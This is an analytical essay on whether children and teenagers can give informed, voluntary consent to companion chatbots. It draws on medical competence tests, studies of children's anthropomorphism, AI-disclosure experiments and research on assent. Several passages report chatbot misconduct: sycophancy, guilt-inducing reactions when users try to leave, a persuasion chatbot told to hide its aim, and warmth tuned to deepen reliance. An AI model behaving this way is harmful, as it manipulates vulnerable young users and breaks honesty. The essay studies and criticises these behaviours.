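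Even a firm finding about risk would not settle how much decision-making ability to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the problem to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether failure means losing breakfast or a place at chef school, but one might reasonably want a better cook when more depends on the result. For this reason, some philosophers would require greater competence for dangerous choices. Others object that competence should mean the same thing whatever a person chooses.

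Parents thought that more than half of the children who failed the interview (33 children) could make a well-considered decision. A parent who says that a 9-year-old "knows it's only a computer" may therefore be overestimating how well the child can use that knowledge to make a decision.

### Whether other studies agree

Later evidence partly supports the age limits that Hein and her colleagues wanted others to test on a new group of children. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) describes a study in which McGregor and Ott used the same interview to ask people aged 12 to 24 about giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for future research. After adjusting for health literacy and affluence, McGregor and Ott found no significant difference in overall capacity across those ages.

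This is probably the closest medical parallel to one part of what Leah agreed to. A biobank keeps personal material for years and may use it for purposes not yet known, much as a chatbot company may keep a teenager's messages. The result suggests that if a young adult can consent to this kind of storage, many 12-year-olds can too. But both groups may misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Kasperbauer and Halverson add that adults and teenagers alike often don't realise that a biobank will keep their samples indefinitely and share them with others.

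Results were less encouraging in a German study of 12 children aged 7 to 12 with ADHD or a related behavioural disorder. Clinicians thought every child competent, but the MacArthur interview classed them all as incompetent. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients*, which summarises this study, notes that the children also understood less than their parents. Most of the children were at or below the age where the Dutch team would expect trouble, so the finding does not contradict the Dutch ages. It does show that two reasonable methods can reach opposite conclusions about the same child.

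The tests may also be unfair to teenagers. *The use of the MacCAT-CA with adolescents (2009)* examines a related MacArthur interview, which courts use to assess whether a defendant is fit for trial. In data from 1,393 people, five of its questions worked differently for 11- to 15-year-olds than for adults. Some, such as those about juries, were harder for the younger group than for adults with the same underlying ability. An interview about chatbots could instead be unfair to adults if it used words that teenagers know and many adults don't.

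### Calm and emotional decisions

Psychologists distinguish between "cold" decisions, which people make calmly, and "hot" ones, which they make when upset, excited or under pressure. The largest international comparison is *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues, 2019), which covered 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in cities in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Sweden and the United States.

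To measure cognitive capacity, the researchers tested working memory, asked people to repeat strings of digits backwards, and counted how many words they could produce in a minute. They measured what they call psychosocial maturity with four other tasks:

- a questionnaire about resisting pressure from friends;
- choices between less money now and more money later;
- a gambling game in which players had to learn to avoid losing decks of cards;
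- a puzzle that showed how long people paused before their first move.

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from the age of 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. They call the difference a "maturity gap". An earlier study of more than 900 people found the same pattern, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*.

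Icenogle and colleagues' figure of 16 is an estimate of the age at which ability stops growing, while the Dutch team's figure of 11.2 is an estimate of the age at which children have enough ability for one particular kind of decision. The two figures are compatible, because a 12-year-old can have enough ability for that decision and still improve for several years.

The maturity gap is clearer in some countries than in others. Cognitive capacity followed much the same path in every country except Jordan, but psychosocial maturity varied a great deal, and in Jordan and Kenya it was not significantly related to age. Across the whole sample, age explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so people of the same age evidently differ widely in self-restraint. The study also compared different people at each age rather than following the same people as they grew up.

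Icenogle and colleagues propose a legal age of 16 for decisions in which time pressure, strong emotion and coercive influence are unlikely to interfere, and 18 or later for decisions in which immaturity may distort judgement. They acknowledge that even young adults can decide badly when emotionally aroused, so their results give no special reason to set the higher age at 18 rather than later.

Leah makes both kinds of decision. She was calm when she opened an account for chemistry homework in September, but she probably isn't when she writes to the chatbot at midnight after her parents have quarrelled. If a company tested her in September, it would learn how well she thinks when she is calm, which might be a poor guide to what she does when she is miserable.

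But none of the tasks in the study involved loneliness, affection or confiding in anyone. It is reasonable to guess that a teenager who can't wait for a larger sum of money will also find it hard to close a comforting chat, but the study did not test this. Many conversations with a companion are fairly dull, and a girl telling it about her lunch may be as calm as any patient.

### From a drug trial to a companion chatbot

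The Dutch children had advantages that users of companion chatbots rarely have: an explanation prepared in language a child could follow, time to think, and the chance to talk to their parents. In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* (2015), Hein, De Vries and colleagues say that such decisions are generally cold. They doubt that the same children would cope as well with sudden traffic hazards or "stressful peer-interactions".

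Leah first confided in the assistant because of a falling-out with a friend, which is an interaction of this kind. Many children say that talking to a companion chatbot feels like talking to a friend, although a chatbot is not a peer. The researchers' doubt therefore applies to the situations in which a child is most likely to turn to a companion chatbot.

The study recommends that both the child and a parent consent from the age of 12 until the law lets the young person decide independently. In the researchers' view, parents provide direction and limits that help the child decide well. A company that cited the study to justify letting 12-year-olds sign up by themselves would be leaving out the recommendation that a parent also consent.

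Hein and colleagues advise assessing children individually, whatever their age, when a mental disorder gives reason to doubt their competence. Some of the teenagers who rely most on an AI companion may be anxious or depressed, and the average result for a group of hospital patients could overstate these teenagers' competence.

If 12-year-olds do well in these tests because someone explains things to them properly, then a young chatbot user's apparent incapacity may partly result from a bad explanation. A company could fix that by telling the child in plain words what it stores, who can read it and how the persona may change, and then checking that the child has understood. It would be much harder to supply a parent's judgement or a calm state of mind.

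### Whether the tests leave out emotions and values

The philosopher Louis Charland criticises the MacArthur approach for treating competence as a matter of thinking and neglecting emotion. He argues that people need emotions to care about what happens to them, so a test of competence should also check for emotional capacity.

Appelbaum replied in *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?* (1998). He thought Charland's argument was still too focused on thinking, but he accepted that there might be a better one, because emotions help people process information. Before anyone added emotional capacity to the test, he wanted proof that assessors could measure it and that measuring it would be useful. He also warned against making the standard too demanding, arguing that in a free society all but a tiny percentage of people should be able to make their own decisions,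 even bad ones.

This last argument is strong for adults, who start with the right to decide and could lose it under a demanding test. It is weaker for children because they mostly start without that right, and a test is a way for some of them to gain it. However, a legislature that required emotional maturity only of minors would be holding them to a standard that many adults would fail.

Appelbaum's demand for a workable measure is harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people tend to call an emotional influence bad when they dislike the resulting choice. An assessor who thinks chatbots are unhealthy might see Leah's fondness for hers as a sign of incompetence, but not see the same fondness for a horse that way. Critics also worry that a test of emotional capacity would penalise autistic people, whose feelings may differ from the norm without impairing their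 decisions.

Good evidence suggests, though, that the existing interviews miss something. In one British study, ten young women with anorexia scored about as well as healthy people on the treatment version, yet most intended to keep losing weight. Some said being thin mattered more to them than their families or staying alive. Many people would hesitate to call these patients competent, but it is hard to explain why without simply disapproving of their values.

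Hein and colleagues raise a milder version of this problem for children. A child may reason well from "immature values", which later change, and may then regret the decision. The researchers hoped that their experts had noticed such values. If the experts missed them, the study counted too many children as competent.

For example, a 12-year-old might say that she prefers an AI companion to her classmates because it never argues with her. Her reasoning is sound if she most wants an easy relationship. At 16 she may value friends who do argue, and wish she had spent more time learning to get along with them. But adults' values change too, and most people give up some of the friends they had at 12. The possibility that her preference may change is a good reason to make the arrangement easy to leave, but a weaker reason to treat her present choice as worthless.

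### An interview about a companion chatbot

The questions below illustrate how the four abilities could apply to a companion chatbot. Nobody has tested these questions on children, and they assume that an adult has first explained how the chatbot works. The last column is an estimate, based on how well the Dutch children of about that age handled information explained to them.

| Ability | Question | A good answer | Could a typical 12-year-old give one? |
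|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | What happens to the things you tell it? | The company keeps them, staff may be able to read them, and the chatbot can bring them up later. | Yes |
| Understanding | When it says it missed you, what is going on? | A program is producing words, and it was not waiting for anyone. | Yes |
| Appreciation | What would change in your week if it were switched off? | Particular times and people, such as "I'd have no one to talk to after training on Tuesdays." | Yes, after some weeks of use; probably not before starting |
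| Appreciation | How could you tell if you were relying on it too much? | Signs in the child's own life, such as no longer replying to a friend. | Some could |
| Reasoning | You've had a fight with your best friend. What is good and bad about telling the chatbot, and about telling your sister? | At least one real advantage and drawback of each. | Yes |
| Reasoning | What would your parents and your friends think about you using it? | A likely reaction, and whether it matters to the decision. | Yes |
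| Expressing a choice | Do you want to keep using it, use it without memory, or stop? | A clear choice that stays the same when the interviewer asks again. | Yes |

A 12-year-old might therefore pass most of the interview. The two questions about appreciation are harder, and her answer to the first may depend on when she is asked. A child who has never used a companion can only imagine what losing it would be like. After two months she can answer from experience, but by then she may be attached to the chatbot and have a reason to give whatever answer lets her keep it. In a drug trial, the interview can take place before treatment starts, when the child has less to lose by saying no.

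The question about relying on the chatbot too much has a different problem, because an interviewer can mark an answer wrong only if the facts are reasonably well known. If a 12-year-old boy answers, "I wouldn't, it's just an app," he sounds a little like the woman with gangrenous feet, who did not believe that the danger applied to her. But her surgeons knew that her feet would not heal. Nobody can be as confident that the boy will become dependent, and he may well be right that he won't.

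The standard for appreciation is also disputed. On the minimal reading, a child only has to believe that the facts apply to her, which many 12-year-olds could do. Some philosophers think a person must also be able to imagine what it would feel like to live with each outcome, which is close to Lord Scarman's standard in *Gillick*.

However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites many studies showing that adults are bad at predicting their own feelings. If the law applied the stricter reading consistently, it would disqualify most adults along with Leah. A legislature that wants to set the line at 18 therefore needs another reason, such as the greater harm a mistake might do to someone still growing up.

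## Whether a young user's agreement is informed and voluntary

Even a 12-year-old who is competent to decide about a companion chatbot gives valid consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse.

### What children think a chatbot is

Many children can explain that a chatbot is a computer program, but it is harder for them to appreciate what this means for them. A child who does appreciate it realises that her chatbot isn't lonely on the evenings she goes out, and that its sympathy is poor evidence that her friends were in the wrong. She could pass a school test on language models without appreciating this, and still feel guilty about leaving the chatbot to go to bed early.

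*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of under-18s who used chatbots built on large language models. In eight of the studies, children showed "dual consciousness", the reviewers' term for knowing that people programmed the chatbot but treating it as a being with thoughts and feelings. A child might explain that humans programmed the chatbot and then ask for its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma think these children are willingly suspending disbelief rather than confused about reality.

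*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* quotes a user of the companion app Replika who knew "in the back of my head" that the companion was an AI but was still happier for having it. Feeling attached to a companion while knowing it is an AI doesn't prove that a user is incompetent to consent. An adult who cries at a film is in roughly the same state, and her crying is no reason to doubt her capacity to decide to watch it. The problem begins when the user acts on the feeling instead of the knowledge.

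Jayathilake and Ma sort their findings by Piaget's stages of development, which match age only roughly.

| Approximate age | How children in the studies responded to chatbots |
|---|---|
| 2–7 | Treated them as friends, teachers or parent figures; saw them as made by people but able to think for themselves; showed no sign of recognising disclaimers |
| 7–11 | Confided secrets; recognised disclaimers such as "As an AI language model"; sometimes rejected a chatbot after repeated failures |
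| 12 and over | Confided secrets; recognised disclaimers; in one study, formed romantic relationships with chatbots and deliberately abused them to provoke a reaction |

The boundaries in this table are imprecise. Few of the studies included children under 6, so a behaviour may be missing from the first row because nobody looked for it. Many studies did not report exact ages, and the reviewers counted a study that spanned two stages under both. Most of the research involved only one or a few sessions with an educational chatbot, so it provides little evidence about a bond that forms over many evenings.

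A chatbot's appearance seems to matter less than its conversation. In ten of the studies, children attributed human qualities to chatbots that looked like trees, cartoon animals or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that giving a chatbot a robot's face may do little to stop children from treating it as a person.

A parent's presence may affect how young children interpret an AI. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) studied children's brain responses as they made up stories with an AI, with a parent, and with both. When children were alone with the AI, activity in a brain region that may help people think about other minds was correlated with how perceptive they thought the AI was. The researchers suggest that children who talk to an AI alone may do extra work to interpret it as a social partner, but brain activity can't show what a child believes.

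Beliefs about chatbots can also change with use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to warmer or colder versions of the same AI model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Afterward, those with the warmer versions scored about 5 percentage points higher on a measure of belief that AI is conscious and has feelings, although most participants still thought AI was not conscious. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect.

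A girl who correctly explains when she signs up that a chatbot has no feelings might be less sure two months later. A company that checked her understanding only at sign-up would miss the change.

### How adolescents respond to a chatbot that disclaims feelings

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested two ways for a chatbot to talk to a young person with a problem. They recruited 284 American parents online, each with one child aged 11 to 15. Parent and child separately read two invented conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. An AI model wrote both conversations, which were almost equal in length, and participants read them in random order.

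In the relational style, the chatbot speaks in the first person and expresses care and commitment, telling the student that it is "always here to listen" and is proud of them. In the transparent style, it is still supportive but says that AI does not have feelings, and it refers to what many students feel and what research shows. Both chatbots encourage the student to talk to the group, and in both conversations the student decides to try.

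| Preferred style | Adolescents, for themselves | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Nearly one adolescent in ten wanted neither. Of all the adolescents, about 60% chose the relational style. Parents were more cautious than their children, but most of those who expressed a preference still chose the relational style for their child.

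The adolescents also rated each chatbot on five-point scales.

| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | Yes |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. If so, a company could make its chatbot less intimate without making it less useful, which would be good news for regulators. But the gap in trust was significant, and the gap in helpfulness was larger, so adolescents may find the transparent style somewhat less helpful.

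A high human-likeness score does not mean that an adolescent believed the chatbot had a mind. The researchers averaged five items, and only one asked how "aware" the chatbot seemed, while another asked how clearly it communicated. Within this narrow age range, older adolescents rated the chatbots no less human-like than younger adolescents did, though they trusted the relational chatbot slightly less.

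Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational style tended to report poorer family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average and about two-thirds of children score between 40 and 60). The adolescents themselves also tended to report more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. Parents' ratings of their children's depression did not differ significantly between the two groups.

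The adolescents who preferred the relational style were about as anxious as the average child, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were calmer than most. The finding therefore doesn't show that warm chatbots attract unusually anxious children. Nor does the association between anxiety and preference establish a cause. Anxious adolescents may look for warmth, heavy chatbot use may worsen anxiety, or something else, such as how their parents treat them, may affect both.

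The study has two other important limits. Participants read short transcripts about somebody else's problem, so their ratings of closeness reflect first impressions, not attachment. In the transparent style, the chatbot disclaimed feelings, but it also dropped the praise, the promises and most of the personal tone. The study therefore doesn't show how adolescents would respond to a chatbot that admits it has no feelings but is still warm.

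These adolescents saw both styles side by side and knew that each was an AI, which is more information than most users get before they start, so a regulator can't dismiss their preference as a simple mistake about what the chatbot is. However, they chose calmly, in a survey of about 15 minutes, and the choice committed them to nothing.

### Whether notices that a chatbot is an AI make a difference

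Disclosure alone has changed how younger children respond to a robot. In *Transparent robots* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 interacted with a social robot, which told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, apparently because they saw it as less human. Children may still befriend a robot that they know is not alive, according to a University of Amsterdam (2021) description of van Straten's earlier work.

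A notice made no such difference to adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026). They asked 1,500 British adults to talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. One group saw no notice. A second saw a label before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

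The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a notice and by 13.1 points in the group with the AI label. The label also did not noticeably reduce people's warmth towards the chatbot. Among those who read the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot about 5 points colder.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The robot may have told the 8- to 10-year-olds something they had not fully grasped. It also described what it lacked, while the label only identified the chatbot as an AI.

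Leah is more like these adults, since she already knows that her homework assistant is an AI. A notice like the third group's would explain why the assistant asks her questions every night, for example by telling her that users write more when the chatbot asks them something. None of these experiments tested such a notice on users of a companion chatbot, and its effect might fade with repetition. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that a company could misstate its intentions, so they want the law to make such disclosures binding and open to audit.

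An honest explanation of a companion's warmth may be difficult to write, because the warmth need not come from instructions that a developer could show users, as a political campaign could with its chatbot. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's preferences in single, short interactions, when a warm style is most appealing. To be truthful, a developer might have to tell users that people liked such replies in brief tests, and that nobody checked whether they still liked them two months later.

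UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. They criticise laws, such as those in New York and California, that require regular reminders. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what their companion is and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or tell the whole school, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

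They also think a reminder could hurt. A girl whose only comfort comes from a chatbot may feel more alone when she is reminded that nobody is there. In the worst case, they suggest, she might want to leave this world to join the companion in its own. They cite a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

The first part of the case is stronger than the second. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that labels add little for people who already know they are talking to an AI. But it doesn't follow that reminding these people makes them confide more, since they already had that reason to confide. The final message shows that a young person can want to join a chatbot, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused the wish. The two researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

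Other researchers want more disclosure. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on chatbots as companions, accepts that a single notice may not prevent attachment but recommends continuing reminders, including during emotionally charged exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder could do the most damage during those exchanges. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, similarly recommend that systems encouraging users to confide make clear that the chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care.

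None of these studies randomly assigned reminders to teenagers who were already attached to a companion, the experiment that would best settle the dispute. Until someone runs that experiment, it is probably safer to explain the important facts early and in calm moments than to interrupt a teenager with a notice while she is describing a terrible day. Such an interruption is unlikely to teach her anything.

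A notice can also help make consent informed without reducing attachment. A patient who hears about the risks of an operation and goes ahead has still made an informed choice. Likewise, a teenager may learn that her AI companion has no feelings, believe it, and continue the relationship.

### Flattery, constant availability and reliance

A well-informed user may still not be choosing freely. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on Reddit posts to describe many subtle pressures on teenagers.

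The researchers collected 895,600 public posts from 260 Reddit communities and used keywords to narrow them to 9,884. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, based on clues such as a stated age or mentions of parents and exams. After some cleaning, they used the model to extract quotations and kept only those that matched the original post word for word, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software grouped the quotations by topic, and two of the researchers reviewed the groups and arranged 53 topics into seven themes.

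In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was correct for 95% of the posts it attributed to teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of those it should have found. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The method also favoured troubled users, because posts received extra points for combining words about attachment with words about distress, and the researchers told the model to prioritise quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping.

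The study therefore can't show how common these experiences are. The largest theme, which covers guilt, stigma, trouble at school and loss of control, includes 1,730 of the 3,930 posts, but this doesn't mean 44% of teenage users have such problems. The study is useful for its detailed accounts, which the researchers paraphrased to protect the people who wrote them.

Constant availability was much of the appeal. One user could get support without waiting for permission, an appointment or a friend to be free. Others used the chatbot to try out new pronouns or to practise telling a crush how they felt. These users had good reasons for their choice, and a theory of consent under which they were all victims would be hard to believe.

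Other accounts describe choices that the users themselves did not endorse. One user with exams coming up kept choosing the chatbot over revision. Another gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A third had a panic attack after waking to find the site down, and a fourth kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable.

Knowing that the chatbot was artificial did not always help. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though the user knew it wasn't real. Some chatbots encourage such guilt by acting upset when a user is about to leave. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) similarly describes a woman who felt guilty for not spending more time with the chatbot she credited with keeping her alive. A quiz about facts would miss this failure of appreciation, because the user has the right belief but acts as if it were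 false.

Flattery affects how a user judges the relationship. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) discusses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear. Chatbots often give way too easily when a user challenges them, and people typically underestimate this bias. Users who depend on a chatbot emotionally may find it especially hard to notice when to be sceptical. If a young user asks a chatbot whether she relies on it too much, it tends to give an answer that pleases her, and its owner has an interest in what that answer is.

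The best evidence that reliance can grow even when enjoyment doesn't comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, which made a model more or less friendly by adjusting its internal calculations. In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants' sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, rose over the month, and did so faster with the friendlier versions.

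For 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues call this "wanting" without "liking" and regard it as an early sign of dependence. It was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version of the AI than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. The researchers estimate that one extra person would develop the pattern for every 11 people who had the friendly, emotional conversations.

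Moderate friendliness produced the most attachment, and the most effusive versions put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less friendly than the version with the strongest effect, but models had been getting friendlier since 2023. Participants noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, but this mostly didn't make them more attached. A rule that limited only persistent memory might therefore do less than its supporters expect.

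These results also call for some caution because all the participants were adults, and the conversations were short and part of a study. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something they are able to give up. Most participants did not show the pattern of growing attachment and falling enjoyment. The trial makes it plausible that a warm chatbot can weaken some users' control over their use, but it doesn't show that Leah has lost hers.

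### Whether attachment undermines later consent

Suppose that in November the company asks Leah whether she wants to continue, and she says yes. One could argue that her answer should count for little. She is now attached, and saying no would mean losing the one she confides in. The company's product helped create that attachment before anyone asked for her agreement, so her answer may reflect the attachment as much as her opinion of the product. The same objection would apply to a firm that gave people free cigarettes for two months and then asked whether they wanted to continue.

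Arguably, attachment to a chatbot does not by itself invalidate a young user's consent, just as attachment to a spouse does not invalidate a decision to stay married. Human friendships also form without a decision, and by the time a girl could ask whether one is good for her, she would already miss it if it ended. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites longitudinal studies which found that users' bonds with chatbots, much like human bonds, deepened as users confided more and felt that the chatbot responded to them.

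The reply succeeds against the simplest version of the argument. Attachment alone can't invalidate Leah's agreement, so anyone who thinks the agreement is invalid has to point to some difference between the chatbot and a friend.

One possible problem with Leah's agreement is that the company can change or withdraw the companion without asking her. This is a real grievance, but friends can also leave without asking. Leah began confiding in the chatbot because two of her friends had left that way.

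A chatbot's lack of resistance may make a teenager's agreement less voluntary. A friend gets tired, disagrees, and wants to talk about her own problems. This friction is unpleasant, but it gives a teenager regular occasions to notice how the friendship is going and whether she still wants it. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees gives her few. One Reddit user found that real people struggled to meet expectations formed by using the chatbot. But a chatbot is easier to leave in some respects, since no mutual friends will take sides and she won't have to see it at school.

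The most important difference is probably that a company can engineer the attraction and hide its methods. A manipulative friend can do some of this, but she can't test different levels of warmth on thousands of people and keep the one that brings them back most often. Kirk and colleagues did roughly that for research, with ethical approval and the participants' consent. A company with the same tools could do it for profit, though not every company necessarily does.

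Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that one way to judge whether influence is acceptable is to see if it survives being explained. The chatbot was only half as persuasive once people could read its instructions, so part of its influence had depended on concealment. Most friendships would survive a similar explanation. If Leah learned that a friend was kind to her partly because she wanted to be liked, she would probably not mind. If she learned that the chatbot asked its nightly question to lengthen her sessions, and she still wanted to continue, her agreement would be more credible than it is now. If she felt tricked, there would be good reason to doubt that her earlier agreement was voluntary.

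The test isn't perfect, because an influence can still be too strong after someone understands it. Smokers, for example, know why cigarettes are hard to give up. Kirk and colleagues suggest also looking at whether the relationship still benefits the user. They note that excitement fades in healthy human relationships too while attachment deepens, but there the attachment brings real benefits. In their trial, people felt less understood by the AI over the month, while their sadness at parting grew. The trial had no comparison group who made a human friend, so the contrast with friendship comes from other research.

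Both experiments studied adults, so none of this is specific to minors. Teenagers may differ because their self-restraint matures later than their reasoning and because they have fewer alternatives. An unhappy adult can book a therapist or move out, but a 14-year-old often needs permission to get help.

A choice can be voluntary even when a person has few alternatives. A patient with cancer may have no good option except chemotherapy, but her consent is still valid, partly because the hospital did not cause her cancer. By the same reasoning, Leah's loneliness in September does not invalidate her decision to talk to a chatbot, because the company did not cause that loneliness. This reasoning no longer holds if the chatbot's design has since helped to keep her away from other people, because the company would then be relying on consent that it had made harder for her to withhold.

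A company can't easily tell which of these situations a particular user is in, and she may not know either. But if attachment distorts Leah's answer in November, it probably makes her more inclined to continue, so her yes is weaker evidence of what she wants than it would have been in September. If she says she wants to stop, she says it despite that attachment, and there is much less reason to doubt her.

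## Assent, refusal and the ability to leave

Doctors and researchers who doubt that a child can consent still ask for her assent, which demands less of her than consent does. In medicine, an adult normally gives permission as well, but a company that offers a companion chatbot directly to a teenager may have only the teenager's agreement. Assent may therefore suit these chatbots less well than its lower demands suggest.

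### Where assent came from

The idea grew out of research ethics. Kasperbauer and Halverson explain that the Nuremberg Code, written after the crimes of Nazi doctors, ruled out medical research on children because they could not give voluntary consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of principles for American research, allowed it, but said that even young children should have the chance to choose "to the extent they are able" and that researchers should generally respect their objections.

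American research regulations have included children's assent since 1983. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) covers studies that the federal health department conducts or supports. An ethics board must check that the researchers will seek the children's assent and their parents' permission. The rules set no minimum age for assent. The board decides whether children are able to assent, either for a whole study or child by child, based on their ages, maturity and psychological state. It can drop the assent requirement if the children's abilities are too limited for them to be consulted, or if the study offers an important health benefit that is available only through the study.

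Medical care was slower to adopt assent. William Bartholome drafted a statement for the American Academy of Pediatrics in 1985, and the Academy published it ten years later as *Informed consent, parental permission, and assent in pediatric practice* (1995). Under this policy, doctors should help the child understand her condition, tell her what to expect, check what she has understood and whether anyone is pressuring her, and then ask if she is willing to accept the care. If she will be treated regardless of her answer, they should tell her so. In 2016 the Academy reaffirmed that patients should assent to care "whenever reasonable", as Healio (2016) reported.

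Many doctors may not follow the policy closely. The clinicians in one study, *Assent for treatment*, knew little about assent and were largely unaware of the Academy's advice. They accepted that children should take part in discussions but were reluctant to let them decide.

### Disagreement about age and meaning

Researchers don't agree on how old a child must be to assent. Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children*, reviewed 79 studies that enrolled children and sought their assent. Only 28 specified a minimum age, which ranged from 5 to 13 with a median of 7.5, and only 14% of those 28 gave a reason for the age chosen. Of the 79 studies, 33 didn't specify how researchers obtained assent, and only 13 reported what researchers told the children.

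A legislature would not find a well-founded age of assent here. Leah, at 14, is older than all of these minimum ages, so the harder question in her case is what her assent would mean.

Cheah and Parker (2014), in *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings*, point out that guidelines variously describe assent as "acquiescence", "knowing agreement" and "active agreement". They find all of these puzzling. If a child isn't competent to decide, it is unclear what her agreement adds. If her refusal can stop the study, her parents' consent is not sufficient, and if her parents refuse, her assent has no effect.

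One example is a study in Bangladesh of teenagers who had survived severe malaria as small children. Local rules required the parents' consent and then the teenagers' assent. Field workers felt uncomfortable asking for assent after the parents had agreed, because people there disapproved of contradicting parents. They also thought that the older teenagers should consent for themselves. Some of the girls were already married and had children.

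### Involving a child and getting her permission

Spriggs resolves much of the puzzle by distinguishing a child's assent from parental permission, since "agreement" can refer to either. A researcher who explains a blood test to a 7-year-old and asks if she is willing respects her by involving her in the decision. But her parents' permission is what protects her and limits the researcher's power. Because assent doesn't have to provide that protection or limit, it needn't meet the standards of informed consent. For the same reason, Spriggs thinks assent makes sense only together with parental permission.

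Cheah and Parker agree that when a child is not competent, assent means involving her in the decision. But they think a competent child should consent or refuse for herself, whatever her age or her parents' wishes. As a practical guide, they ask whether the decision is about as complex as those the child already makes for herself. Hein and colleagues would have both the child and a parent consent from the age of 12.

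This guide gives a mixed answer for Leah. She has been deciding for years whom to trust with a secret, so she could probably decide to tell one to a chatbot. She has much less experience of letting a company keep her secrets and use them to shape what it tells her next.

Spriggs would object that competence doesn't settle who should have authority. Cheah and Parker reasonably answer that parents don't always know or serve a teenager's interests. They also admit that researchers who need to recruit participants might exaggerate a child's competence, so they propose that an ethics committee approve how the researchers will judge it. Even the view most favourable to young people's own consent therefore requires someone outside the study to check the researchers.

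### When a child refuses

Refusal requires less understanding than assent. *Child's objection to non-beneficial research* (Waligora, Różyńska and Piasecki, 2015) compares two ways of deciding whether a child's objection counts. Under a capacity-based model, it counts only if the child understands enough to assent. Under a distress-based model, it counts if the child finds the procedure unpleasant and can show this, even without words.

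They argue that researchers should respect both kinds of objection when a study offers the child no direct benefit. Taking part is good, but nobody has a duty to do it. A 31-year-old woman can refuse to give a nasal swab without having to read the information sheet first. They see no reason to reject a child's uninformed refusal if an adult's is good enough.

The argument applies well to companion chatbots, since no child has a duty to have one. A 7-year-old who calls a chatbot creepy doesn't have to explain why. The argument is weaker if the chatbot is part of a treatment that is doing the child good, because paediatricians sometimes override a young child's objection to treatment. In research, Spriggs would allow overriding a child's objection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a study offers an important health benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. Few companion chatbots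 are likely to meet that condition.

Children also object through behaviour, which someone has to interpret. Babies cry at almost anything, so Waligora and colleagues rely on researchers and, above all, parents to work out why a child is distressed. Teachers College, Columbia University advises researchers to observe a young child's usual behaviour before asking for assent, then watch her non-verbal reactions as well as listen to her answer.

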